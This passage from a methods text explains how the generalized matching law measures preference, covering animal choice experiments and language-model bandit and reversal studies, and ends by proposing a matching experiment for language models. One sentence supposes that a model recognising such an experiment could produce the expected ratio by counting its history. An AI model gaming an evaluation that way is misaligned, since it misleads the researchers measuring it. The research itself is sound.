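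The same line gives an exchange rate. For the animal to choose X and Y equally often, Y must produce rewards about 2.4 times as often as X, because 2.4^0.8 is about 2. If the animal's sensitivity were only 0.5, a bias of 2 would mean that Y had to produce rewards four times as often. Sensitivity therefore causes a problem similar to that of the noise scale in the random utility model. Two animals with the same b can differ in how much they would give up for X, so the exchange rate, which accounts for sensitivity, is a better way to compare them than b alone.

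### From bias to a scale of preference

If two options yield different foods, a constant preference for one of them appears in b, because payoff rates do not explain it. In 1976, Miller used this idea to place hemp, wheat and buckwheat on a single scale of value. Pigeons chose between each pair of grains in separate conditions, all on variable-interval schedules. Miller assumed that the birds matched their choices to the value of the payoffs, and used the two conditions with buckwheat to estimate the values of hemp and wheat relative to it.

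Those two estimates predict the birds' choices in the third pair, hemp and wheat. For example, if hemp were worth 3 units of buckwheat and wheat 1.5, the birds should favour hemp over wheat by 2 to 1 when both are delivered equally often. Their choices were generally close to the predictions. This is better evidence of a preference than a good fit to any single pair, because the predictions would have failed if the birds' preferences had formed an intransitive cycle.

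Matthews and Temple (1979), in *Concurrent schedule assessment of food preference in cows*, tested six dairy cows. Each cow pressed one of two plates with her muzzle to get three seconds at a food hopper. At first, both hoppers held chopped hay and paid equally often, about once a minute, so any lean had to come from something other than the food, such as a liking for one side. One hopper then held hay and the other dairy meal, a concentrated feed, while the researchers varied the payoff rates. They divided the bias into two parts:

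log b = log b₀ + log q

Here b₀ is the bias toward one option when both yield the same food, and q is the preference between the foods. Suppose a cow presses the right plate 1.5 times as often as the left when both yield hay, and 3 times as often when the right plate yields dairy meal instead. If both plates deliver food at the same rate throughout, her preference for dairy meal over hay is 3 / 1.5 = 2.

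Sumpter, Foster and Temple (2002) report in *Assessing Animals' Preferences*, a review of work at their laboratory in New Zealand, that the preferences stayed roughly constant as the payoff rates changed. This matters because a preference is supposed to be a stable disposition. If q had changed with every new payoff rate, it would have reflected the schedules as much as the cows. The preferences were small, and some cows favoured hay while others favoured dairy meal.

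A later experiment by Matthews extended the scale to six kinds of silage. He paired each one with crushed barley as the standard, then offered the cows new pairs of feeds. The scale based on plate presses predicted which feed the cows would favour and by how much, while the scale based on time predicted only which one they would favour. Matthews suspected that the cows needed different amounts of time to handle different feeds, and a later study by Foster and colleagues confirmed that chewing time contributed to the discrepancy.

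Flevill used the same approach with six hens and three foods made from wheat. The hens' pecks favoured plain wheat over puffed wheat by about 4 to 1 on average, and over honey-puffed wheat by nearly 3 to 1. When both hoppers held plain wheat, all six hens favoured the right hopper. Plain wheat was on the left in the other conditions, so this side bias worked against it and cannot explain the preference. Individual hens' ratios for plain over puffed wheat ranged from about 2 to 1 to about 8 to 1. Honey-puffed wheat ranked above puffed wheat on average, but this order is less secure because two of the six hens reversed it when preference was measured by time spent.

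A much simpler test would be to put both foods in front of an animal and measure how much of each it eats. Sumpter and colleagues explain why this often measures the strength of a preference poorly. When cows strongly preferred one of two freely available foods, they ate all of it and none of the other on 34 of 35 occasions. When they had a weak preference or none, they usually finished one food and then the other, and which one they started with depended on its side of the chamber. The shares eaten were therefore almost always either 100 or 50 per cent.

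Martin found a similar pattern in six brushtail possums, which chose between foods under three different procedures. On interval schedules, one possum was close to indifferent between rolled oats and a mixture of barley and sunflower seeds. When both foods were freely available, the same possum ate only oats in some sessions and only the mixture in others. An observer who saw just one of those sessions would have inferred an absolute preference, though the possum showed hardly any preference on the interval schedules. Martin concluded that concurrent schedules were a good way to measure the degree of preference, though they required a lot of time and equipment.

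The method can also measure a preference about something that accompanies the payoff. McAdie and colleagues let hens peck two keys for the same food at the same rate, but pecking one key turned on a recorded sound and pecking the other turned it off. They moved the sound to the other key every ten minutes. For most sounds, the hens pecked less on the noisy key, and this bias grew as the volume rose from 90 to 100 decibels. The hens most avoided a recording of other hens at feeding time in a commercial poultry shed. In a later study, the bias from a given sound stayed fairly constant when the researchers changed the rates of food delivery.

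### What else the bias contains

In the equation, b includes every constant influence other than payoff rate, whether or not it reflects preference. A bias toward one side is the easiest of these to remove. A researcher can run an equal-goods control, as Matthews and Temple did, or reverse the sides and average the logarithms of the two choice ratios. The second method also corrects for position bias in a prompt. With animals, reversing the sides works only if they have learned the new arrangement after each reversal.

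In an experiment by Walker, a hen pecked one of two keys to open a door, waited for a minute beside either another hen or an empty box, and then moved on to the same food either way. When Walker moved the other hen from side to side between sessions, the subjects showed little preference. When the other hen stayed on one side until the subject's choices settled, and Walker then ran a matching condition on the other side, all six subjects pecked more for the companion's side, by ratios from about 1.3 to 1 to nearly 5 to 1. Reversing the sides too quickly had hidden the preference, probably because the hens could not keep track of which key led where.

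Unequal effort is harder to deal with because researchers must also decide what counts as a choice. Sealey and colleagues made six hens complete a small unit of work before they could receive a payoff. In one comparison, each unit lasted eight seconds but took at least two pecks on one key and eight on the other. The hens completed more of the easy units and spent more time on them, but they pecked the harder key more, where each unit required four times as many pecks. In another comparison, the units required equal numbers of pecks, but one lasted four or eight times as long as the other. The hens completed more of the short units but divided their time almost evenly between the two keys.

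A researcher could therefore report opposite preferences, or none, from the same sessions, depending on whether she counted pecks, units or minutes. Completed units responded most consistently to the changes in effort and duration, which is a reason to count whole choices where possible. A similar problem would arise if a language model picked short tasks more often than long ones but wrote more words on the long ones. The best remedy is to make the options require equal work. If that isn't possible, the researcher can measure the bias from unequal work when both options yield the same good, and subtract it.

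Even when two options require the same work, one of them may change how fast the animal works. McAdie found that hens pecked less while a key played white noise, but most hens hardly changed the time they spent on that key. One hen pecked the noisy key about 30 per cent less than the quiet one while spending slightly more time on it, so she seems to have avoided the noise only if preference is measured by pecks rather than time. McAdie concluded that the noise was unpleasant because it suppressed pecking in the same way as an electric shock. That conclusion relies on a comparison with other experiments and would not follow from the size of the bias alone.

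The result also applies only to the goods as the researcher delivered them. An animal may get more of one food than of another in three seconds at a hopper. Sumpter and colleagues therefore warn against inferring a general preference for barley from a preference for three seconds of barley over three seconds of dairy meal.

### When goods affect each other's value

For b to be a constant, the animal's liking for one good must not depend on how much of the other it has received. This is roughly true of two similar grains, because either will satisfy a hungry pigeon, but not of dry food and water. If a rat's food lever starts to deliver food more often, the rat eats more, becomes thirstier and may press the water lever more. Its choices would then shift away from the lever that now delivers more often, and the fitted sensitivity could even be negative. No single value of b would then describe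 how much the rat prefers food to water, because that preference depends on what it has just eaten or drunk.

Researchers can check for this by testing several payoff ratios, because an experiment that uses only equal payoff rates cannot reveal it. If the points lie on a straight line with a normal slope, as they did for the cows, treating b as constant is reasonable. If the line bends or slopes the wrong way, researchers should measure the preference separately at different levels of hunger and thirst.

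Matching bias shows which food a hen takes when two are available, but it may be a poor guide to how much she will work for each food on its own, even when the foods are similar. In *Demand Equations for Qualitatively Different Foods Under Fixed-Ratio Schedules*, Foster, Sumpter and colleagues (2009) first ranked three foods by the matching biases of six hens. Plain wheat came first and puffed wheat last. The hens then worked for one food at a time as the researchers changed the number of pecks required. One measure of demand was generally largest for puffed wheat, the least preferred food, possibly because each reward of puffed wheat contained less grain, so a hen needed more rewards to get enough.

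### Ratio schedules and exclusive choice

On ratio schedules, a small difference between two options can lead an animal to choose only one of them. Suppose X rewards one press in 10 on average and Y rewards one in 20. Time away from Y doesn't make the next press there more likely to be rewarded, so the animal has no reason to go back. The equation for strict matching leads to the same result. The ratio of rewards on these schedules is always twice the ratio of choices, so each option's share of rewards can equal its share of choices only if the animal always chooses the same option.

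*Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys chose between identical doses of cocaine, each of which required five responses. One option delivered the drug every time, and the other only half or a quarter of the time. The monkeys consistently chose the more reliable one. As with a language model at temperature 0, such a result shows which option the chooser favours but not by how much. To measure the strength of the preference, a researcher could gradually increase the number of responses required for the favoured option until the animal switches to the other.

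*Concurrent nonindependent fixed‐ratio schedules of alcohol self‐administration* notes that most choice studies avoid the problem by using interval schedules, which increase contact with both options. That study instead linked the ratio requirements of the two options, which led the animals to switch more often. When the requirements were large, the animals responded at the highest rate for 16 per cent alcohol, at a lower rate for 8 per cent, and at the lowest rate for no alcohol. So ratio schedules can measure strength, but only if the researcher designs them to keep both options in use.

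Exclusive choice can also occur on interval schedules if one option is much better. To prevent it, many preference experiments link the two timers. When food is ready at one option, the timer for the other stops until the animal collects that food. An animal that wants more of its favourite food then has to visit the other option occasionally. Matthews and Temple left one of the two hoppers empty to test whether linked timers could create a false appearance of interest. Four cows stopped pressing either plate, but two continued to press both at least occasionally. The researchers concluded that linked timers may make strong preferences look weaker, although they thought the effect was usually small.

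### Maximizing or following local payoff rates

Researchers have disagreed about what produces matching. One view is that animals maximize, dividing their choices to get the most payoff over the whole session. On two interval schedules, matching comes close to doing this because an animal collects most of what both options offer. The other view is that animals meliorate, moving towards whichever option currently has the higher local payoff rate. The local rate is the number of payoffs an animal gets from an option divided by the time it spends there.

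*The active time model of concurrent choice* explains how this leads to matching. As the animal spends more time at the better option of two interval schedules, the payoffs there do not increase in proportion, so the local rate falls. The local rate at the neglected option rises. The animal stops shifting when the two are equal:

R1/T1 = R2/T2, which is the same as T1/T2 = R1/R2

The animal ends up matching without comparing the total payoffs from different ways of dividing its time between the two options. The theory does not specify how far back an animal looks when it estimates a local rate, so a researcher must choose that period before making a detailed prediction.

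Both theories predict something close to matching on two interval schedules, so researchers need other arrangements to tell them apart. In one possible arrangement, an animal earns one payoff per minute of work at X, on a ratio schedule, while at Y a payoff becomes available two minutes after the last one was collected. If the animal visits Y for one second in every 20, it spends 95 per cent of its time at X and earns about 0.95 payoffs a minute there. It also collects about 0.46 a minute from Y, for a total of about 1.4. An animal that meliorates would keep shifting time to Y as long as each minute there yielded more than a minute at X. It would settle at about half its time on each and earn roughly 0.5 a minute from both, for a total of 1, which is almost 30 per cent less than it could get with the brief visits.

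In *Concurrent fixed-interval variable-ratio schedules and the matching relation*, Rider gave five rats a choice of this general kind. The generalized matching law described how they divided their responses and time, but every rat had a bias towards the ratio schedule, which is the direction maximizing predicts. The bias could also come from how the schedules reward response speed. Baum and Grace point out that ratio schedules keep rewarding faster responding at speeds where interval schedules have almost stopped doing so. Pigeons on ratio schedules learn to flick or nibble at the key so that one head movement registers as several pecks. Rider's result therefore fits either a mixture of matching and maximizing or matching with a bias unrelated to maximizing.

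Prelec (1982) worked out that, for a family of schedules, matching and maximizing predict the same behaviour only if their predictions satisfy Luce's choice axiom. Under this axiom, which is also built into the logit model, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. Prelec judged that the evidence from animals strongly favoured matching over maximizing. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* describes matching as optimal in some circumstances and suboptimal in others.

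The dispute affects what b means. If an animal meliorates and values each payoff from X twice as much as one from Y, it divides its time so that it gets the same value per minute at each option. If the two options deliver payoffs equally often, it spends twice as long at X, so b is 2, the ratio of the values. If the animal maximizes, b need not equal that ratio, because the best division of time also depends on the schedules and any penalty for switching. In the mixed-schedule example, an animal that meliorates gives Y half its time while valuing the two payoffs equally. A researcher who assumed that it was maximizing would conclude that it valued Y's payoffs far more than X's. The same uncertainty arises with artificial learning agents, whose rule for turning payoffs into choices may differ from an animal's.

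## Repeated choices with payoffs in AI agents

Many artificial agents learn by a rule that a programmer wrote, so researchers know how they turn payoffs into choices. Researchers can use these agents to see how much of an allocation can come from the rule rather than from what the agent values. Language models are harder to interpret because researchers have to infer both the rule and the preference from the same choices.

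### Learning rules that produce matching

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between options A and B, and a single number, θ, sets its probability p of choosing A. After each choice, the agent compares the payoff r with r̄, its average payoff so far, and changes θ by

η × (r − r̄) × (x − p)

Here x is 1 if the agent chose A and 0 if it chose B, and η is a small learning rate. A better-than-average payoff from A raises θ, and a better-than-average payoff from B lowers it. Averaged over many trials, the change is

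η × p(1 − p) × (payoff per choice of A − payoff per choice of B)

As long as the agent uses both options, θ settles only when A and B yield the same payoff per choice. This is the matching relation from the animal experiments, and the agent reaches it even though the rule doesn't specify it.

In 2006, Loewenstein and Seung proved a general version of this result for brains. They showed that matching generally follows if the connections between neurons change according to how payoffs vary together with the neural activity behind a choice. In 2008, Sakai and Fukai showed the same for actor-critic learning, a common design in which one component (the actor) makes the choices and another (the critic) estimates the expected payoff. Their agents matched even on schedules where another allocation would have earned more. The rule above credits each payoff only to the choice that immediately produced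 it, so it ignores how a choice affects later payoffs. Loewenstein and Seung found that also crediting all earlier choices leads to maximizing instead.

The schedule and the rule can both change the allocation while the agent's values stay the same. Suppose that on each trial a payoff becomes available at A with probability 0.3 and at B with probability 0.1, and waits there until the agent collects it. An agent with the rule above settles at about 79:21, where each option yields roughly 0.35 payoffs per choice. If payoffs don't wait, so that A gives a payoff 30 per cent of the times it is chosen and B 10 per cent, the same agent ends up always choosing A. A second agent estimates the average payoff from each option and chooses between them with logit noise, at a noise scale of one-third. On the schedule where payoffs wait, it settles at about 63:37. Fitting the generalized matching law would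 put its sensitivity at about 0.5, although it values every payoff just as the first agent does.

Some rules can also produce a lasting lean toward one of two identical options. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes an old hypothesis called the law of effect, under which an agent chooses each option in proportion to the total payoff it has received from it. Suppose an agent starts with one point credited to each of two options, A and B, which pay one point equally often when chosen. Early luck makes the agent more likely to choose one of them, which then brings that option more payoffs. The long-run share of choices that go to A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so 60 per cent of such agents would end up choosing one option at least 70 per cent of the time. Each agent would have a stable disposition that it acquired by chance and would probably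 not acquire again after a restart.

### What switching adds

Suppose two agents both choose A on 70 per cent of trials. One makes each choice independently. The other perseverates, meaning it tends to repeat its previous choice regardless of the payoff that choice gave.

| | Independent agent | Perseverating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices for A | 70% | 70% |
| Trials on which it switches | 42% | 6% |
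| Average run on A | 3.3 trials | 23.3 trials |
| Average run on B | 1.4 trials | 10 trials |
| Chance of A after choosing A | 70% | 96% |
| Chance of A after choosing B | 70% | 10% |

The independent agent switches whenever an A follows a B or a B follows an A, which happens on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of trials. If an agent's switching rate, s, is far from this figure, its choices are not independent. When each choice depends only on the one before it, the correlation between neighbouring choices is

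λ = 1 − s / (2p(1 − p))

and n choices carry as much information about the agent's long-run share as n(1 − λ)/(1 + λ) independent ones. For the perseverating agent, λ is 1 − 0.06/0.42 = 0.857, so 100 choices carry about as much information as 8 independent ones.

A researcher who ignores an agent's tendency to repeat its last choice can easily mistake habit for preference. In 100 tosses, a fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 70:30 less than once in 10,000 tries. An agent with no preference that switched options on 6 per cent of trials would produce such a split in about a third of its 100-trial sessions. Researchers can avoid this mistake by running many separate sessions and treating each one as a single observation.

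To find out what drives the individual choices, researchers can regress each choice on what came before it. Lau and Glimcher did this in 2005 with two monkeys that chose between options on a schedule much like Herrnstein's. A model of this type is

log odds of choosing A = c + Σ α_k × (payoff from A minus payoff from B, k trials ago) + Σ β_k × (choice k trials ago)

with past choices coded as +1 for A and −1 for B. The weights α show how strongly recent payoffs affect the choice, the weights β show the effect of past choices, and the constant c is the lean that neither explains. Lau and Glimcher found that recent payoffs influenced the monkeys most, but that they also needed the past choices to describe the behaviour accurately.

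The two agents in the table show why past choices matter. If payoffs have no effect on either agent, the regression gives the independent agent a constant of 0.85, which corresponds to a 70:30 split, and no effect of its previous choice. It gives the perseverating agent a constant of 0.45 and a weight of 2.65 on the previous choice. A constant of 0.45 by itself would produce a split of only 61:39. The agent's tendency to repeat its choices made the split more uneven, so the allocation alone would overstate its preference.

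A simpler analysis counts how often the agent repeats a choice that was rewarded (win-stay) and how often it switches after one that was not (lose-shift). Both rates are needed to tell whether the agent responds to rewards. An agent that repeats 95 per cent of its choices regardless of reward has a win-stay rate of 95 per cent, which could be mistaken for a response to reward if its lose-shift rate of 5 per cent were not also reported.

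### When switching is good tactics

An agent may also switch because switching improves its chance of a payoff. Suppose a rich option gives a payoff 30 per cent of the time. At a poor option, a payoff becomes available with probability 0.1 on each trial and stays until the agent collects it. The chance that a payoff is available there n trials after the last visit is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 10 per cent on the first trial, 19 on the second, 27 on the third and 34 on the fourth. From the fourth trial on, the poor option is more likely than the rich one to give a payoff on that trial. An agent that switches to it then need not have changed its mind about which option is richer, or like variety.

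An agent also earns more by waiting longer between visits to the poor option. Each visit empties that option, so returning every fourth trial earns about 0.311 payoffs per trial, compared with 0.300 for never visiting it. Visiting every tenth trial earns the most, about 0.335. An agent that picks the better option one trial at a time therefore splits its choices 75:25 and switches on half of its trials, while one that plans for the whole session splits them 90:10 and switches on a fifth, even though both want only payoffs. To interpret either pattern as a preference, a researcher has to know the schedule and how far ahead the agent plans.

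Win-stay is also a poor tactic at the option where payoffs stay available until collected, because an agent that has just collected one there has only a 10 per cent chance of finding another on the next trial.

### Language models on bandit tasks

In a bandit task, an agent chooses repeatedly among options and must learn from experience how likely each one is to give a reward. For a language model, the experimenter usually puts the results of earlier trials in the prompt and asks for the next choice. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) tested four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on five bandit tasks. In the training phase of each task, the options appeared in fixed pairs or triplets. The same options then appeared in new combinations, and the models chose among them without feedback.

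The models learned to choose the better option in each training set fairly well, but their later choices depended partly on how an option had compared with its original partners. In one task, an agent that maximized its payoffs would have picked the option with the better record against its partner on 50 per cent of test trials. The models picked it on 58 per cent, and on 72 per cent when the prompt had stated the comparison after every round. An option can therefore look valuable because it was originally paired with a poor one. This makes it risky to apply a preference found in one pair to another, although the animal researchers did so successfully with buckwheat or barley as a common standard.

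In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash four tasks of 100 rounds each and compared the models with 110 people. After each round, they gave the model its payoff and the payoff it would have received from the other option. They presented this history either as an ongoing chat or as a complete summary in every prompt. They ran each combination of model and format 40 times on each task.

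A pure recency rule picks whichever option had the higher payoff in the previous round. On average, this rule matched 78 to 91 per cent of the models' choices, depending on the model and format, and 67 per cent of people's choices. These averages overstate how well the rule explains the models' choices. In one task, a risky option gained 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise lost 10, while the safe option always gave 0. An agent that always chose the risky option would match the recency rule about 90 per cent of the time, even if it ignored every payoff.

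In another task, which provides better evidence, option B paid 9 points in half of the rounds and option A paid 6 in the others, so an agent that averaged its past payoffs would choose B. In the chat format, Gemini and GPT always chose the option that had paid in the previous round. So Gemini chose B in 50 per cent of rounds and GPT in 51 per cent, which could be mistaken for indifference. People chose B 65 per cent of the time and followed the previous round much less closely.

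GPT also split its choices evenly in another task, but for a different reason. The safe option again gave 0 points, and the risky one usually lost 1 point but occasionally gained 10. In the chat format, GPT chose the risky option in 49 per cent of rounds. The recency rule matched only 56 per cent of its choices, while a rule of staying after a positive payoff and otherwise switching matched 92 per cent. Because positive payoffs were rare, an agent that followed this second rule exactly would switch on about 95 per cent of rounds. In both tasks, GPT's choices followed simple rules, although the allocation alone would have suggested that it had no preference. Horowitz and Plonsky also found that the sampling temperature had very little effect, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the even splits.

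More recent models seem to have the opposite tendency and stay with one option for too long. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets, X and Y, 100 times per run, with 200 runs in each condition. The models saw only the payoff from the planet they had chosen. When both planets gave a payoff 25 per cent of the time, each model divided its choices fairly evenly on average across runs. At temperature 0, the most uneven average was Gemini's 61:39. But in 90 to 97 per cent of the individual runs at that temperature, the model chose one planet at least 80 per cent of the time.

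At temperature 0, the runs probably diverged because their early payoffs differed by chance. The models almost always tried X first and tended to stay there if it rewarded them early. A researcher who ran a single session would seem to find a strong preference for one of two identical planets, much as with the agents that follow the law of effect, but would find almost no preference after averaging all 200 sessions. Neither result would reveal the models' actual tendency to settle on one planet and stay there.

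Wang, Ward and Zhang explain this with a learning model in which values change slowly and the agent nearly always picks the option with the higher value. The explanation is doubtful because their equation has no term for perseveration, the habit of repeating a choice, and it caps how strongly a difference in value can affect the choice. If payoffs count as 0 or 1, a planet that pays a quarter of the time has a typical value of 0.25. Even at the cap of 5, an agent would prefer it to a planet valued at 0 only about 78 per cent of the time. DeepSeek and Gemini chose the same planet again after about 97 per cent of losses. Perseveration may well explain the difference, and the paper suggests adding it to the equation.

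When one planet gave a reward 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, the models chose the better one on 95 to 98 per cent of trials at temperature 0. This does not test the matching law, because with fixed odds both maximizing and strict matching allow an agent to settle permanently on the better option. The same was true for animals on ratio schedules.

Models can also produce an even split without any payoffs. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. Each model made ten decisions and saw a list of its earlier ones. When told to choose each letter with probability one-half, five models chose the named letter 49 to 55 per cent of the time. They did this by switching letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 per cent of the time, whereas independent choices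 would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, but with independent choices only about 12 would. The sixth model, Nemotron, switched 41 per cent of the time and chose the named letter 65 per cent of the time.

These models were following an instruction to randomize, so their choices are not evidence of a preference. But the result shows that a model can use the record in its prompt to keep its choices close to a target ratio. A model that recognized a matching experiment could produce the expected ratio in the same way, by counting its past choices and payoffs instead of responding to them as a pigeon does.

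### Reversals

A researcher can distinguish a habit from a response to payoffs by reversing which option has the higher payoff. An agent that follows payoffs will switch options, while one that chooses out of habit will not. If the agent cares about an option for its own sake, its preference for that option should persist after the reversal but weaken as the other option's payoff advantage grows.

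Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, gave three models 200 runs of 250 trials on each of two schedules. The two options' chances of winning were 80 and 20 per cent, 20 and 80, or 50 each. On one schedule these sets of odds came in a fixed order, and on the other the next set was random. The odds changed once the model had chosen the target option in at least 7 of its last 10 trials, or after 16 trials if it had not. The prompt warned that the better option might change several times, but did not say when. The table gives the results for the random schedule, with a group of people for comparison. Perseveration is the average number of trials on which an agent kept choosing the old best option after a change.

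| | Switched after a loss | Perseveration | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.8% | 27.4 trials | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 21.0% | 10.1 trials | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 10.9 trials | 131 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 trials | 137 |

All three models repeated more than 93 per cent of winning choices. DeepSeek also repeated 96 per cent of losing ones, so the outcome made almost no difference to its next choice.

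A low rate of switching after losses is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that its current option wins 80 per cent of the time rather than 20 per cent. One loss should reduce its confidence only to 69 per cent, so it should stay. A second loss in a row should reduce it to 36 per cent, so it should switch. Gemini switched after a loss less than half as often as the people did, but won almost as often. A better test of rigidity would count how often an agent switches after two or three losses in a row.

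The perseveration figures are also hard to interpret. Each set of odds lasted at most 16 trials, so an average of 27 means that the count often continued after the odds had changed again, when the old choice may have become the right one. This may partly explain why the models perseverated longer on the random schedule than on the fixed one, yet won more often on it. The ordering of the agents is more convincing than the exact lengths, since DeepSeek also persisted longest on the fixed schedule and switched least after losses.

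Other experiments show that not all models are rigid. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a participant must discover a sorting rule from feedback, and the rule later changes without notice. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that every model tested except DeepSeek got more matches right than people. One reason may be that a wrong answer in this task is much clearer evidence of a change than one loss from an option that normally loses 20 per cent of the time. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared how long agents stay with a chosen goal and also found large differences. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people, while a model called Centaur switched more often than the task required, possibly in part because it often failed to name an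 available option.

*S1CogBench* (2026) found a similar range on a bandit task in which the better option changed. Three models chose the new best option on 37 to 55 per cent of the first five trials after a change, and on 83 to 91 per cent of trials 15 to 19. Another model, Minitaur, chose the same option on all 800 trials because its reported probability for that option never fell below one-half. That probability still varied from 56 to 93 per cent, so something in the task was affecting the model, but a researcher who recorded only actions would have called it completely insensitive.

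A statement in the prompt can also make a model rigid. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, had four models play rock-paper-scissors and choose on each trial whether to face Sam or Alex. For the first 40 trials, the model had a 70 per cent chance of beating one opponent, for example Sam, and a 15 per cent chance each of a tie and a loss. For the next 40, the experimenters reversed the odds, making Alex the better choice. In half the conditions, the prompt included a rule about the opponent who was initially the better choice, such as that Sam was not very good at the game. The experimenters also turned the models' extended reasoning on or off.

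All four models adapted less well when they had the rule. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast barely responded to the change, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash responded more. Extended reasoning had limited effects that differed between models. A model that stayed with Sam throughout the second block would win about 6 of the 40 games on average, compared with 28 against Alex.

GPT-5.2's choices were more rigid with the rule than without it, so at least part of its lean toward playing Sam came from what the prompt had told it. An observer who saw only the choices might have attributed the lean to liking or habit. The model may have believed the statement and failed to correct that belief after the later losses, or it may have treated the statement as guidance from the user. In either case, the lean is weak evidence of how much the model values playing Sam.

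### Repetition in the context

When a prompt lists a model's past choices and their payoffs, the options the model chose most often are also named most often. If repetition alone makes a name more likely to appear in the model's next answer, an early tendency to choose one option could reinforce itself even when those choices lose.

In *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested how repeated mentions of an object affect the probability of an agent's next actions in a text-based household simulation. Agents often receive written instructions, called skills, that describe how to do a task. The researchers took 165 moments from successful runs and changed only how many times the skills mentioned an object such as a microwave (0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times), keeping the word count the same. They then compared the probabilities the model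 gave to candidate next actions, including one that used the object but was impossible at that moment, such as opening the microwave.

The more often the object appeared, the more support the model gave to the matching action, even though the situation had not changed. Replacing the object's name with another word greatly reduced this support, while replacing an unrelated word that appeared equally often had little effect. The main results come from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and two larger models showed the same pattern. In a separate test of 185 moments when the agent could take the competing action, repetition made the model select it more often. Showing the model the same text as an image greatly weakened the effect, even though the model could still detect which object appeared most often.

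A skill is a set of instructions, so a model might reasonably treat repeated mentions as a sign of what matters. Repetition could have a weaker or stronger effect in a list of past choices, which is a different kind of text. An experimenter could test this by giving the model invented histories that vary how often an option appears separately from how often it was rewarded. If the model favours the option with more mentions when both options were rewarded equally often, repetition is producing part of the apparent preference.

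*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) also used invented histories, giving agents that search for information a record of earlier searches that had led nowhere. In eight of the nine models with a full set of comparisons, agents were less likely to switch strategy after this record than after a neutral history. The reduction was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven of these models and much larger in the eighth, a Qwen model. The Qwen model appeared to switch even less when the record described the work as someone else's, which fits better with an effect of the text itself than with commitment to work the agent believed it had done.

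Perseveration in a language model may therefore have a different cause than habit in an animal. A habit stays with the animal, but an experimenter can edit a model's record of its choices. For example, she can replace the full list with a short table of each option's payoffs, or shuffle the order of the trials. If the repetition disappears, it depended on how the history was written. Any remaining tendency to favor an option is more likely to reflect a preference.

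### A matching experiment for language models

No published experiment appears to have fitted the generalized matching law to a language model's choices on interval schedules, although a recent or little-known one may exist. In the bandit and reversal studies, each option's odds of reward stay fixed until the experimenter changes them, so these studies can't provide the estimates of sensitivity and matching bias that animal researchers obtain. The following design is a proposal adapted from the animal experiments.

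The model would choose between two interval schedules, each of which makes a payoff available with a set probability on each trial. Three pairs of probabilities would be enough to start with, such as 0.3 and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and 0.1 and 0.3. A choice immediately after a switch would never earn a payoff, as in Herrnstein's experiment. The options' labels and their order in the prompt would vary randomly between sessions.

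As in the experiment with cows, both options would at first yield the same thing, such as a point. One option would then give the model a short creative task to do, and the other a repetitive task of similar length. Dividing the matching bias in the second phase by the bias in the first would give the model's preference between the tasks. The experimenter would need to check that the model does not tire of one kind of task within a session.

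The main practical risk is that the model will settle on one option and never return to the other. The payoff ratio would then be undefined, so the session would provide no estimate. Linking the two timers, as animal researchers do, would help. If the model still did not switch, that would indicate strong perseveration or an extreme preference, and swapping the goods between the two labels in new sessions would help distinguish the two.

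The number of sessions matters more than their length. If a model switches on only 6 per cent of trials and divides its choices 70:30, then 150 trials carry about as much information as 12 independent choices. Thirty such sessions would carry about as much as 350. The researcher would discard the early trials of each session, while the model was still learning the payoffs, and regress the remaining choices on past payoffs and past choices. The researcher could also show the model the full history in half of the sessions and a short summary in the other half, to measure the effect of repetition in the prompt.

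Before testing a language model, the researcher should run the same analysis on simple programs whose learning rules and preferences she has set herself. If the analysis cannot recover a preference she built into a program that tends to repeat its previous choices, its results for a language model cannot be trusted. She should also include a condition that pairs an interval schedule with a ratio schedule, to check whether the model is maximizing. If it is, its matching bias would not directly measure how much it values each good. If the model's choices barely follow the payoff ratio in any condition, the fitted bias would mostly reflect a habit or a favourite label, even if the estimate is precise.

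## Single forced choices between tasks

A record of past choices in the prompt can distort a language model's next choice, so most researchers who study task preferences ask for only one choice per conversation. The model sees two tasks, picks one and, in some designs, carries it out. An uneven split between the tasks therefore can't come from the model repeating an earlier choice or following an earlier reward. The order of the two tasks still affects the choice, and for some models it matters more than the tasks themselves.

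### The Bradley-Terry model with a position term

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option i a score β_i and predicts choices from the differences between scores. Researchers can allow for position bias by adding a constant, α, for the advantage of coming first. If option i comes first and option j second, then

log odds of choosing i = β_i − β_j + α

If i comes second, the sign of α reverses. A computer then finds the scores and the value of α that make the observed choices most probable.

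Suppose a model picks a task over its rival in 90 per cent of trials when the task comes first and in 60 per cent when it comes second. The log odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Their average, 1.30, is the difference between the two tasks' scores, and means the model would pick the task 79 per cent of the time if position had no effect. Half the gap between the log odds, 0.90, is α, so the model would pick the first of two equally valued tasks 71 per cent of the time.

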